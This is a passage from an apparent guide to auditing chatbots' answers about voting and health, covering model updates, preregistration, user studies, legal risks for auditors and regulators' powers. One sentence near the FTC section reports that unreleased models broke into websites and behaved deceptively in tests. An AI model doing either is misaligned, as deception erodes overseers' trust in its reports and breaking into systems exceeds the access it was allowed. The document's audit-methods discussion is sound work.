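- On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave August 2026 instead of January as the date its training data ended, and its comments were about 16% longer on those days.
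- On five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 gave far more neutral scores. It showed no other sign of a change.

Asking a chatbot each day for the end date of its training data is an easy check, but it would have missed the change in Opus. These changes were in judgments and don't show that factual answers about voting also changed.

### When Google stopped writing summaries

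Google's switch from written summaries to bare lists of links, on or around 2 February 2026, was easier to see. It came five days after States United began the second round of its audit. Before the switch, 55.6% of Google's answers in the private browser session mentioned the state's official election website, and afterwards none did. But the average number of links per answer rose from 3.7 to 9.6, so an audit that only counted links would have shown an improvement.

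In spot checks, the researchers found that Google still wrote summaries for questions on other subjects on the same days. This improvised control suggests that Google had changed its treatment of election questions in particular, though an auditor would need more than spot checks to be sure.

The researchers had dated every answer, so they could find the switch in their data and report the two formats separately. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* places the switch between the two rounds of the audit. If that were right, both Google set-ups in the second round would have had the same format, and the comparison between the private session and the election sceptic's account would have been much sounder.

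When auditors notice a change partway through, they should separate the answers collected before it from those collected after. If they can, they should also ask the earlier questions again, so that the new version has answered the full set. If the questions were in random order from the start, the update won't be mistaken for a difference between states.

### Is continuous monitoring worth the cost?

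Metaxa (one of the researchers behind AI Watchman) and Engler argue that researchers should move from occasional audits to systems that question chatbots daily or weekly on many topics and save every answer. Unsaved answers are lost, so researchers studying in 2027 whether chatbots affected turnout in 2026 will need answers saved in 2026. Metaxa and Engler compare this to labour economics, where governments have funded regular surveys of the same people for decades. They doubt that companies will supply the data, because social media platforms have repeatedly restricted researchers' access.

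The cost depends heavily on the number of repeats. Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each prompt 15 to 25 times. Asking six products 300 questions every week, with 20 repeats of each, would produce about 1.9 million answers a year. At the API prices in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's election audit (1.7 to 17.5 cents per answer), the answers alone would cost between $32,000 and $330,000. An auditor needs that many repeats to track a single prompt, but not to track an overall error rate. Running each question once a week would reduce the cost to between $1,600 and $16,000. Rating would then be the main expense, because 94,000 answers at five minutes each take 7,800 hours.

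Monitoring projects reduce the cost of rating answers by measuring things that software can detect, such as refusals or changes in wording, but these measurements don't show whether a deadline the chatbot gives voters is right. A single audit can afford to hire trained raters and prepare careful reference answers, and its findings are specific enough for a company or election office to act on. An audit in the last weeks before an election also covers the period that matters most to voters, even if the chatbots change soon afterwards.

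An auditor could combine the two approaches by asking 30 anchor questions every day, with a few repeats, and running the full audit on fixed dates and whenever the anchor answers shift. Facchini recommends new audits whenever a model changes, instead of once a year, and wants companies to announce such changes. Until they do so reliably, auditors can use the anchor questions to detect them. The auditor should set the threshold for a shift carefully, because a daily test at the 5% level will raise about five false alarms in 100 days.

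### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting any answers. The plan lists the questions (or a hash of them, if they are secret), the number of runs, the definition of failure and the main comparisons. The auditor should also state in it what they will do if the product changes midway. Otherwise they could look at the results first, then keep or drop the answers from before the change depending on which gives the more striking error rate.

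Auditors can still report findings they didn't plan to look for, if they say so. Facchini states that most of the hypotheses took their final form after the first two rounds of data, and that only one prediction was fixed before the last round. The study therefore presents the earlier results as consistent with its theory, not as a test of it.

Vasilyev faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 5. Five days stood out in the data, but a significance test on days picked because they look unusual will nearly always find a difference. Vasilyev instead compared all the days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all the days after it, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly. This test is much better because Anthropic set the release date. It is still weaker than a preregistered comparison, since Vasilyev seems to have chosen that date as the cutoff after noticing that the unusual answers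 stopped then.

### Labelling an outdated result

The auditor should label outdated results and leave them online, since being outdated does not make them mistakes. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* recommends dating every measurement and presenting any ranking as a dated document. The auditor should put the test dates, not the publication date, next to the headline figure, where journalists will copy them.

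A label might read: "Free app, logged out, tested 1–14 October 2026. The company replaced the model on 20 October. We have not retested it." If the auditor doesn't know whether the product has changed, they should say so on the label and give the date of the last check. If the anchor questions still give the same results, the auditor can add that, though a change that affects only other topics can go undetected with a small set of anchors.

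If the audit contains an error, such as a wrong reference answer, the auditor should issue a correction and a new error rate. The auditor should keep corrections separate from notices that a finding is out of date, because a company may describe a finding as wrong when it is only outdated.

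## What does an error rate say about harm to users?

An error rate measures how often a chatbot's answers are wrong, but harm depends on what people do with those answers. A voter who reads a wrong registration deadline will miss the real one only if they believe the answer, don't check it and wait too long. Even then, the chatbot has made things worse only if the voter would otherwise have found the right date.

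An auditor can treat these steps as a chain, in which each share applies to the people left from the step before. The shares below are invented:

| Step | Share | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a chatbot how to vote | – | 1,000,000 |
| Get an answer that could mislead them | 6% | 60,000 |
| Believe it | 70% | 42,000 |
| Don't check it elsewhere | 50% | 21,000 |
| Act on it and lose their vote | 20% | 4,200 |

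Suppose the same million voters had used a search engine instead, and 3,000 of them had lost their vote because of a mistake they found there. The chatbots, which led 4,200 people to lose their vote, then caused 1,200 more lost votes than search would have. If 5,000 people would have lost their vote using search, the chatbots prevented 800 lost votes with the same error rate.

An audit of answers measures only the 6%. Surveys can estimate how many people ask. Pew's October figures, for example, imply that roughly 8 million US adults asked chatbots how to vote. The other steps require research on users.

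### Do people believe the answers, and do they check?

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tracked what people do with a chatbot's answer. The study gave 199 people six factual questions with a chatbot's answer already on the page. Three of the answers, chosen at random for each person, were wrong, and the other three were right. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened. Eighty-two participants opened at least one page other than a chatbot or AI summary for every question, and 63 never opened one.

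Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. Their general trust in chatbots mattered much more. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less and agreed with wrong answers more often. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was friendly and used emojis.

Opening web pages did not clearly make people more accurate, but the researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which search results conflict. For a question about a registration deadline, an official election website would probably be more reliable. The chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the non-AI pages that people opened, so good citations may protect fewer users than an auditor would hope. The participants also knew they were being tracked and had a search button below each answer, so people probably check less in everyday life.

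Users who rely on a wrong answer may not notice the error. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about videos with an AI's help. When the AI gave deceptive answers, participants' accuracy fell by 29 percentage points for short videos and about 33 for long ones, largely because they skipped the video and relied on the AI. Their confidence hardly changed, averaging 4.5 out of 5.

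### What would they have read otherwise?

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of people's conversations with chatbots, points out that chatbots take on requests that might otherwise have gone to search engines, government websites, human helpers or nowhere. Each alternative gives a different baseline for judging harm. A chatbot that is usually right may help a voter who would have asked nobody, but harm one who would have read the election office's website.

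Human helpers make mistakes too. Medicare's helpline staff answered only 61% of GAO's test calls accurately. That figure can't serve as a baseline for a chatbot's answers about voting, because the questions were different. An auditor who wants a human baseline should put the same questions to an election office's phone line in the same weeks and score the replies against the same reference answers.

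A search engine is harder to score because it returns a page of links, and the auditor has to assume how people read them. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated two kinds of reader. A "lazy" one accepts the first result that gives a clear yes or no, and a "diligent" one takes the majority view of the first three such results. The researchers used 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs to test three search engines, those engines' AI summaries, and three language models without web search.

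All nine systems were right 73–79% of the time when they gave a clear answer, but they differed much more in how often they gave one. If non-answers count as errors, search engines with a lazy reader were right on 62–72% of questions, AI summaries on 56–61% and the language models on 34–55%.

Whether non-answers should count as errors depends on what users do next. The model Qwen-Max gave a clear answer to only 43% of questions. It was right on 34% of all questions, the lowest share of any system, and wrong on 9%, while the search engines were wrong on at least 17%. Qwen-Max would mislead fewer people than the search engines but leave far more without an answer. The percentages are rough because a language model derived the reference answers from passages in a 2023 dataset.

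### The NPR and NewsGuard experiment

In August 2026, NPR published an experiment that compared chatbots with web search. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. One was that Ukraine had damaged a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?").

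In mid-July, NewsGuard typed the 30 questions into ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR entered them into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, and saved the first page of results and any AI summary. It left out Yandex's summaries because they rarely appeared.

NPR then compared each AI answer with NewsGuard's fact-checks and asked three things:

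- Did the answer open with an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
- Did it accurately analyse the claim or its sources at any point?
- Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer with three yeses was classed as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete failure, and one with a mixture as "muddled". For example, Meta AI repeated a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, and attributed it to a French magazine that never reported it. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks.

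On average, the chatbots debunked the narrative about three quarters of the time. To compare them with search, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the narrative at all, and a page of search results as a failure if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. By these standards, chatbots failed less often than search results. AI summaries failed more often than search results, but they still debunked the narratives more than half the time. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives they covered, Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between.

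Both standards are lenient. A chatbot could avoid a complete failure with one accurate caveat, and a search engine needed only one sound link, even if it was the last on the page or gave only background. The search standard is probably more lenient, since people are more likely to read a whole answer than to open ten links. With a stricter standard for search, such as Liu and colleagues' lazy reader, the chatbots would probably outperform search by more, and the summaries might no longer do worse than search.

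The samples are also small. The 180 chatbot answers concern only 15 narratives, so the 75% has a margin of error of about 11 points if answers about the same narrative are moderately alike (a ρ of 0.2). Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its poor result comes from fewer than 15 summaries. The questions Bing summarized may also have been harder than the 27 for which Google showed a summary. It would be fairer to compare each summary with the search results for the same question.

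Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint. The questions probably are rare, and NPR's figures can't show how often people encounter propaganda in everyday searches. But rarity matters less when comparing chatbots with search engines, because both were tested on the same questions. Google also handles billions of searches a day, so the answers to a rare question can still reach thousands of people.

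Google could largely settle the question by publishing how often people search for each of the 15 narratives, and how many of those searches assume the story is true. Until it does, outsiders can sample real search logs. In the Chinese logs, the correct answer was "no" for 31% of the yes-or-no questions, and every system did much worse on these. Search engines with a lazy reader got more than 88% of the "yes" questions right but only 32–45% of the "no" questions. Questions that suggest something false therefore seem to be common, even if few are about foreign propaganda.

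### Experiments with real users

The most direct way to measure the effect on users is to assign people at random to a chatbot or to their usual sources, then compare what they decide or believe. Bean and colleagues did this with 1,298 people in the UK, using ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, for instance call a GP or go to hospital. They used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use, which was mainly Google. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* gives the main results:

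| | Right condition | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

An auditor who pasted these scenarios into the chatbots would have reported that the chatbots missed the condition about 5% of the time. People who used the same chatbots missed it about two thirds of the time. The researchers read 30 of the cases and found that participants often gave the chatbot incomplete or wrong information, and that chatbots sometimes gave misleading answers. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that the chatbots often mixed good and bad advice, which users struggled to tell apart.

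The control group is just as important for judging harm. More than half of the chatbot users chose the wrong course of action, but the researchers could not establish that they did better or worse than the control group. A revised version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) notes that chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming the condition, though press coverage summed this up as "no better".

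These models are now old, and newer ones may respond with better questions. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford research network on medical AI, also cautioned that people may describe their own symptoms differently from those in a made-up scenario, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

Chatbots did better in experiments on political knowledge. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, asked 1,147 people in the UK how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid policy. Each person then researched two of the topics, using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated the statements again. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements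 and fewer of the false ones. In a second experiment with 1,711 people, GPT-4o did not measurably make users' beliefs less accurate, even when the researchers told it to flatter users or argue for one side.

The UK AI Security Institute, where most of the researchers work, writes that knowledge rose "to almost exactly the same extent" with chatbots and search. The best estimate of the difference is close to zero, at 0.02 on the scale of the statistical model, compared with an average gain of 0.26. But its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so the gain from chatbots could have been about a third smaller than the gain from search, or about half larger. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences within ±0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends well beyond that range on both sides, so they did not show that the two methods are equally good.

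Two US experiments had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help, and asked about crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher compared a chatbot with an ordinary digital voter guide before California's 2024 referendums. The chatbot's users were better at answering in-depth questions and less overconfident. But BallotBot had access to the official voter guide, so its results are weak evidence about general chatbots that have to find their own sources.

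None of these political experiments tested whether people end up with the right registration deadline. Someone who reads about immigration for ten minutes may see both a false claim and its correction, but a voter looking for a date usually stops after finding one. An election auditor could test this by giving people an invented voter's circumstances, assigning each person to a chatbot or a search engine, and asking what the voter must do and by when. Detecting a difference between 10% and 15% wrong decisions would take about 680 people in each group.

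### Weighting errors by severity

An auditor who can't test users can at least separate out the errors that matter most. IFPG did this for answers about how to vote, finding that 13.9% were wrong or outdated and 5.9% could mislead a voter. Some of the 5.9% may not be among the 13.9%, because Gardner counts skipping a required step as one way an answer could mislead someone, and an answer can skip a step without stating anything false.

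Severity weighting combines such categories into one score. The auditor gives each kind of error a weight, multiplies it by the share of answers with that error, and adds up the results. This can reverse a ranking, as in this invented comparison:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 10% | 2% |
| Errors that could cost someone their vote | 2% | 6% |
| All errors, unweighted | 12% | 8% |
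| Score per 100 answers if a serious error counts ten times as much | 30 | 62 |

The weight of ten is a judgement, and an auditor could pick a number that favours one product. It is safer to set the weights in the preregistered plan, with advice from election officials or doctors, and to publish the share of each kind of error. The auditor can also report the weight at which the ranking changes. In this example, chatbot B is worse if a serious error counts more than twice as much as a minor one, and few people would dispute that it should.

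Weighted scores need larger samples because they depend heavily on rare errors. With 150 answers, chatbot A's 2% rate of serious errors would mean three errors, and those three would account for two thirds of its score.

How much harm an error does also depends on who reads it. A registration deadline given as a week too late does no harm to someone who registers the same day, and a mistake about postal ballots doesn't affect someone who votes in person. IFPG's 5.9% is therefore the share of answers that could mislead a voter, and the share of voters who lose their vote because of such answers must be smaller. The 5.9% is also an average over seven products, so if most voters use ChatGPT, which did better than average, it probably overstates how often they see misleading answers.

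## What may auditors do, and what can regulators compel?

In most democracies, anyone may type questions into a public chatbot and publish the answers. Auditors take more legal risk when they use software to operate the app, or open accounts for invented users, because companies' terms of service often forbid it. OpenAI's terms of December 2024 barred users from extracting answers automatically. Anthropic's consumer terms barred access by bots or scripts except through the API or with permission. Auditors who need thousands of answers therefore have reason to use the API, although companies often object that API answers are not what consumers see.

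### Is it a crime to break the terms of service?

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Christian Sandvig, who had proposed algorithm audits in 2014, and other researchers sued the government in 2016 because they feared prosecution under the Act. Two of them wanted to create fictitious job seekers on recruitment websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. The judge therefore saw no need to decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protects such research. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling.

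The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court ruled 6–3 that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their motive. That helps auditors, who use public chatbots for a purpose the makers may dislike. But the Court left open, in a footnote, whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

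In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research or merely for breaking a website's terms. The department can withdraw this policy, and companies can still sue for breach of contract. For example, after the data firm hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, an appeals court found in 2022 that hiQ had probably not violated the Act, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

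A contract suit can also fail. X, the social network, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts for critical reports. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case as an attempt to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Even so, the legal costs of a successful defence can ruin a small organisation.

### The proposed safe harbour

Companies can also close an auditor's account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI companies and asked them for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for such tests, or at least to give reasons and hear appeals. Longpre and colleagues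 suggest letting an independent body decide who counts as a researcher, since companies could otherwise favour friendly ones.

It is reasonable to set conditions on dangerous tests, because criminals could pose as researchers to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. That concern hardly applies to an auditor who repeats a question about voter registration 300 times.

Companies have since accepted part of the idea. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, while Meta refused. In the code's safety chapter, signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions. But the promise concerns severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so an auditor of voting information could hardly rely on it. OpenAI has also offered approved researchers up to $1,000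 in API credits. At the 17.5 cents per answer that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue paid for GPT-5.5, $1,000 buys about 5,700 answers, but the credits can't be used to test the app.

### What the Digital Services Act can compel

Regulators can get information that outside testers cannot. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them.

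| Power or duty | What it produces | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | The company's own analysis of risks, for example to elections | The Commission, then the public in edited form |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | A yearly check that the company meets its duties, at its own expense | The Commission, then the public in edited form |
| Request for information (Article 67) | Internal documents and data | The Commission |
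| Access for vetted researchers (Article 40(4)) | Internal data for research on risks to society | The researchers, who must publish their results |
| Access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Data that anyone can see on the service | Qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits |

In an "independent audit" under the DSA, unlike the audits discussed so far, the auditing firm checks whether the company has done what the law requires. The firm could conclude that OpenAI had properly assessed the risk to elections even if the firm never estimated how often ChatGPT gives a wrong date.

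The Commission used its power to request information in 2024, some months after AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch had reported errors in Bing Chat. In March it asked Microsoft and other companies how they handled the risks of generative AI. On 17 May it ordered Microsoft to hand over, within ten days, internal documents the company had not supplied about Copilot in Bing and an image generator. The Commission was concerned, among other things, that invented answers could mislead voters. Microsoft risked a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover if it didn't comply.

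That same month, according to Stanusch and colleagues, Microsoft appears to have added the layer that blocked many of Copilot's answers about elections. Microsoft may have been responding to the Commission's pressure or to the European election that June. Companies' replies to such requests are normally confidential, so an outside test like theirs may be the only public evidence of what changed.

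### Is ChatGPT covered?

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, so they do not yet apply in December 2026. After that, breaches could cost it up to 6% of its annual global turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

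Lawmakers wrote the DSA with user-generated content in mind, so it doesn't fit chatbots well. In October 2025, the Commission said the DSA could cover large AI models built into an already designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. Copilot in Bing meets that description, but ChatGPT is a standalone service.

It is less clear whether the duties cover everything ChatGPT writes. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only some of its users, and that ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. They read the decision as applying the extra duties to the search function, and argue that the rest of the chatbot may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. EMARKETER's account suggests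 a broader reading, in which ChatGPT is a search engine because it responds to questions, "including by searching the web".

The difference matters for voters because the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit suggests that chatbots give fewer complete answers when they don't search the web. If the duties covered only searches, they would exclude the answers that most need scrutiny.

Data access could fill some of the largest gaps in outside audits. A vetted researcher could ask OpenAI how many questions about voting assume something false, or how often ChatGPT searches the web before answering one. Auditors now have to guess both. A national regulator has to approve each request, and the company can ask for changes if the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security. AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

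The right to public data is harder to apply to chatbots. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because X's terms barred qualifying researchers from collecting its public data, so the DSA can override terms of service. But a chatbot's answer, unlike a public post on X, doesn't exist until someone asks for it, and it is unsettled whether this right lets researchers send thousands of automated questions.

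### The Dutch regulator's audit

A regulator can also test chatbots from the outside. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), did so before the general election of 29 October 2025 to find out whether chatbots give sound advice on which party to vote for.

The AP based its test on StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established Dutch websites that ask voters about 30 questions and compare their views with the parties' positions. It created fictitious voters whose views matched those of a particular party and gave these profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the AP used 1,500 profiles and asked for the three best matches. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Can you rely on AI chatbots for voting advice?*, give 200 profiles for each party in parliament. With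 15 parties, that makes 3,000, twice Al Jazeera's figure, so one account may count the profiles for each website separately.

The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives about 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, which Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) does not name, the two parties' combined share was over 80%. The chatbots almost never put the Christian democratic CDA or three smaller parties first, even when the profile matched the party's views exactly. Eight days after the AP published these results, the CDA won 18 of the 150 seats.

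If every party had the same number of profiles, a tool that always found the matching party would have put these two first in 2 of 15 cases, or 13%. The gap between 13% and 56% is far too large to be due to chance. But 56% is not the share of real voters who would get this advice, because voters are not spread evenly across the 15 parties. To estimate that share, an auditor needs the results for each party's profiles, weighted by the party's share of voters.

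The reference answer is also open to dispute. A voter's views may fit two parties almost equally well, and the AP says that StemWijzer and Kieskompas show where parties stand and do not give voting advice. Naming a party with similar views to the reference answer is a smaller error than naming one at the other end of the spectrum, but a count of first choices gives both errors the same weight. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, said chatbots can fail to distinguish parties with similar views. That would explain some mistakes, but not why the same two parties gained so often.

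The AP told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on companies to stop their products from giving it. Van der Burgt noted that chatbots already decline some dangerous requests. In the same article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, also opposed asking a chatbot whom to vote for, but had found that people without a university degree were more likely to feel better informed after using one to learn about the issues. A ban on recommendations would still allow that use, but a filter that blocks most questions about an election, as Copilot's did in English in 2024, would restrict it.

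### What followed from it

A report by the AP, acting as the Dutch coordinating supervisor for AI and algorithms, led the interior ministry to start talks with the big chatbot companies, according to an internal ministry memo (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden*, 2026). On 17 February 2026 officials also met Google and TikTok about risks to elections. Google confirmed that its search engine would refer voters to an official election website, according to the interior minister's letter to parliament (Heerma, *Verzamelbrief verkiezingen*, 2026).

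Before the local elections of 18 March, new voting aids built on language models appeared, and some recommended parties that did not exist. One of them, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its creator took it offline. Mirjam Bikker, a member of parliament, asked the government who could act against such tools. The minister replied that no Dutch authority currently had that power (Bikker and Heerma, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*). The minister was still studying whether the government should take a role, because it has traditionally stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral.

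The EU's AI Act may eventually provide that power. It treats AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk and sets strict accuracy requirements for them. The AP wants chatbots that give voting advice to meet those requirements. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, *The National Law Review* reported in July. OpenAI or Google could also argue that a general chatbot isn't meant to influence votes, even if some people use it to choose a party.

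The AP planned to give the minister a second study on 12 March. Beeble, a technology company's blog, reports that it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's chatbot, and that fewer than 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party. Local parties often win many seats in Dutch municipalities, so this looks like a serious omission, though how serious depends on how many test profiles had a local party as their best match.

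Both studies reached the minister, and the first prompted talks with companies, but neither gave anyone the power to demand a correction. The AP could not see inside the products either. Van der Burgt said neither the regulator nor journalists could work out why a chatbot gives a particular answer.

### The American subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they limit harm to children and what they do with personal information from conversations. It used a power that lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

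In October 2026 the FTC went further and sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena that often comes before a lawsuit (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Each is over 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

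The reported demands do not mention wrong answers about voting or health. They followed incidents in which unreleased models broke into websites or behaved deceptively in tests. But the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, and marketing documents would show what those companies promised about accuracy. In 2025 the agency took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found 53%. The agency could use an external audit in the same way against a chatbot maker that advertised a specific accuracy rate, provided the audit's questions resembled the advertised uses.

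Anthropic told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. It had also warned that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Both companies and auditors have reason to worry about a regulator that answers to politicians. In 2025 the FTC demanded documents from NewsGuard, which sued the agency the following year and called the investigation retaliation for its ratings of news outlets.

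### Who pays for an audit, and who profits from it?

An audit's funder may prefer a certain result, and so may an auditor with something to sell. NewsGuard supplies data to AI companies, and Forum AI's business is evaluating AI products. Both can win customers by showing that chatbots fail, but they could also be tempted to judge existing customers leniently. These incentives are reasons to check the auditor's choice of questions and definition of failure, though they don't prove that an error rate is wrong.

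NewsGuard has reported its monitor's results as a combined figure for all chatbots, arguing that the problem affects the whole industry and that naming the worst performer would distract from it. It has since named products, including Le Chat, in other audits. A combined figure keeps NewsGuard from publicly favouring a customer, but readers can't check whether its customers' chatbots do better, and no company can tell which failures are its own.

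The DSA has stricter rules that auditors could adopt voluntarily. A firm that audits a designated company must not have sold it related services in the previous year, and its fee must not depend on the result. The company still chooses and pays the firm, as in financial auditing, so the rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it. Vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds them. NewsGuard and Forum AI would probably not qualify. A nonprofit or university might, but its funders may have views on AI too, so it should name them and state whether they saw the results before publication.

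Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive and a former head of news partnerships at Meta, argues that outside evaluation is necessary because AI companies are otherwise "grading their own homework". She is right, but The Star reports that Forum AI graded the chatbots with its own AI model, built with advice from experts. The 90% failure rate it reported therefore depends on a model designed by a company with a commercial interest. The figure would be much more convincing if Forum AI published how often the model agrees with independent human raters, separately for accuracy, bias and sources.

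### The right of reply

Anthropic responded to Forum AI's study by asking to review the underlying data, and added that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. The other three companies did not comment. Anthropic's request is reasonable, because a company can't fix or contest an error without the prompt, the answer, the date and the reason for the verdict. This is especially true of a verdict of bias, which can't be checked on an election office's website. But how Anthropic trains Claude is not evidence of how Claude answered Forum AI's questions.

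When a company makes other complaints about an audit, such as that users rarely ask the auditor's questions, it often has the data that would settle the matter. Its objection is more convincing if it publishes that data.

Auditors should contact the companies only after collecting all the answers, because a company that learns of the audit earlier may correct its product during the test. Each company should then receive its chatbot's answers, the reference answers and the verdicts, and all companies should have the same deadline to reply. Security researchers commonly allow 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, but that is too long shortly before an election. Ten days may be enough for a few hundred answers. If a chatbot gives voters a registration deadline later than the real one, the auditor should warn the company and the election office at once, even if this spoils part of the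 test.

A review by the company can also make the reported error rate too low. Suppose raters mark 120 of 1,000 answers as wrong, but 20 of those are correct, and the raters miss 20 other answers that are wrong. The true error rate is 12%. The company has an incentive to point out only the 20 false alarms, which would lower the reported rate to 10%. To prevent this, the auditor should have a new rater recheck a random sample of the answers that passed and use the results to estimate how many errors were missed.

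The final report should include each company's reply and list every verdict that changed because of it. The auditor should publish the answers and the raters' codes in a file that readers can sort, leaving out those for questions held back for the next round. Readers who reject Forum AI's standard for bias, for instance, could then exclude the verdicts based on it and calculate their own rate. Donated answers come from people's own chats, which can reveal their health or politics, so the auditor should remove identifying details and ask for consent before publishing them.

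## What would a rigorous audit look like from start to finish?

Suppose a coalition of civil society groups wants to audit four chatbots, A to D, before a national election in an invented country. Each of the country's 20 regions sets its own rules for registering and voting.

### The claim and the sizes

The coalition wants to test whether each product gives false answers to more than one in ten questions about registering and voting. The target population is every such question that adults type into the four free apps, in the national language, during the two weeks of the test. The coalition uses the national election helpline's records as its sampling frame and draws 600 calls at random. Volunteers then type each caller's question the way they would ask a chatbot. Leading questions need a separate test.

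An answer fails if it is outdated or inaccurate. The coalition follows de la Fuente and colleagues in counting an answer as inaccurate if it presents a conditional outcome as automatic or invents a requirement, deadline, document or contact. The coalition reports incomplete answers and refusals separately.

The smallest difference that matters is 5 percentage points, or 5,000 more false answers per 100,000 questions. If the gap between two chatbots were smaller, the coalition would not advise voters to prefer one over the other.

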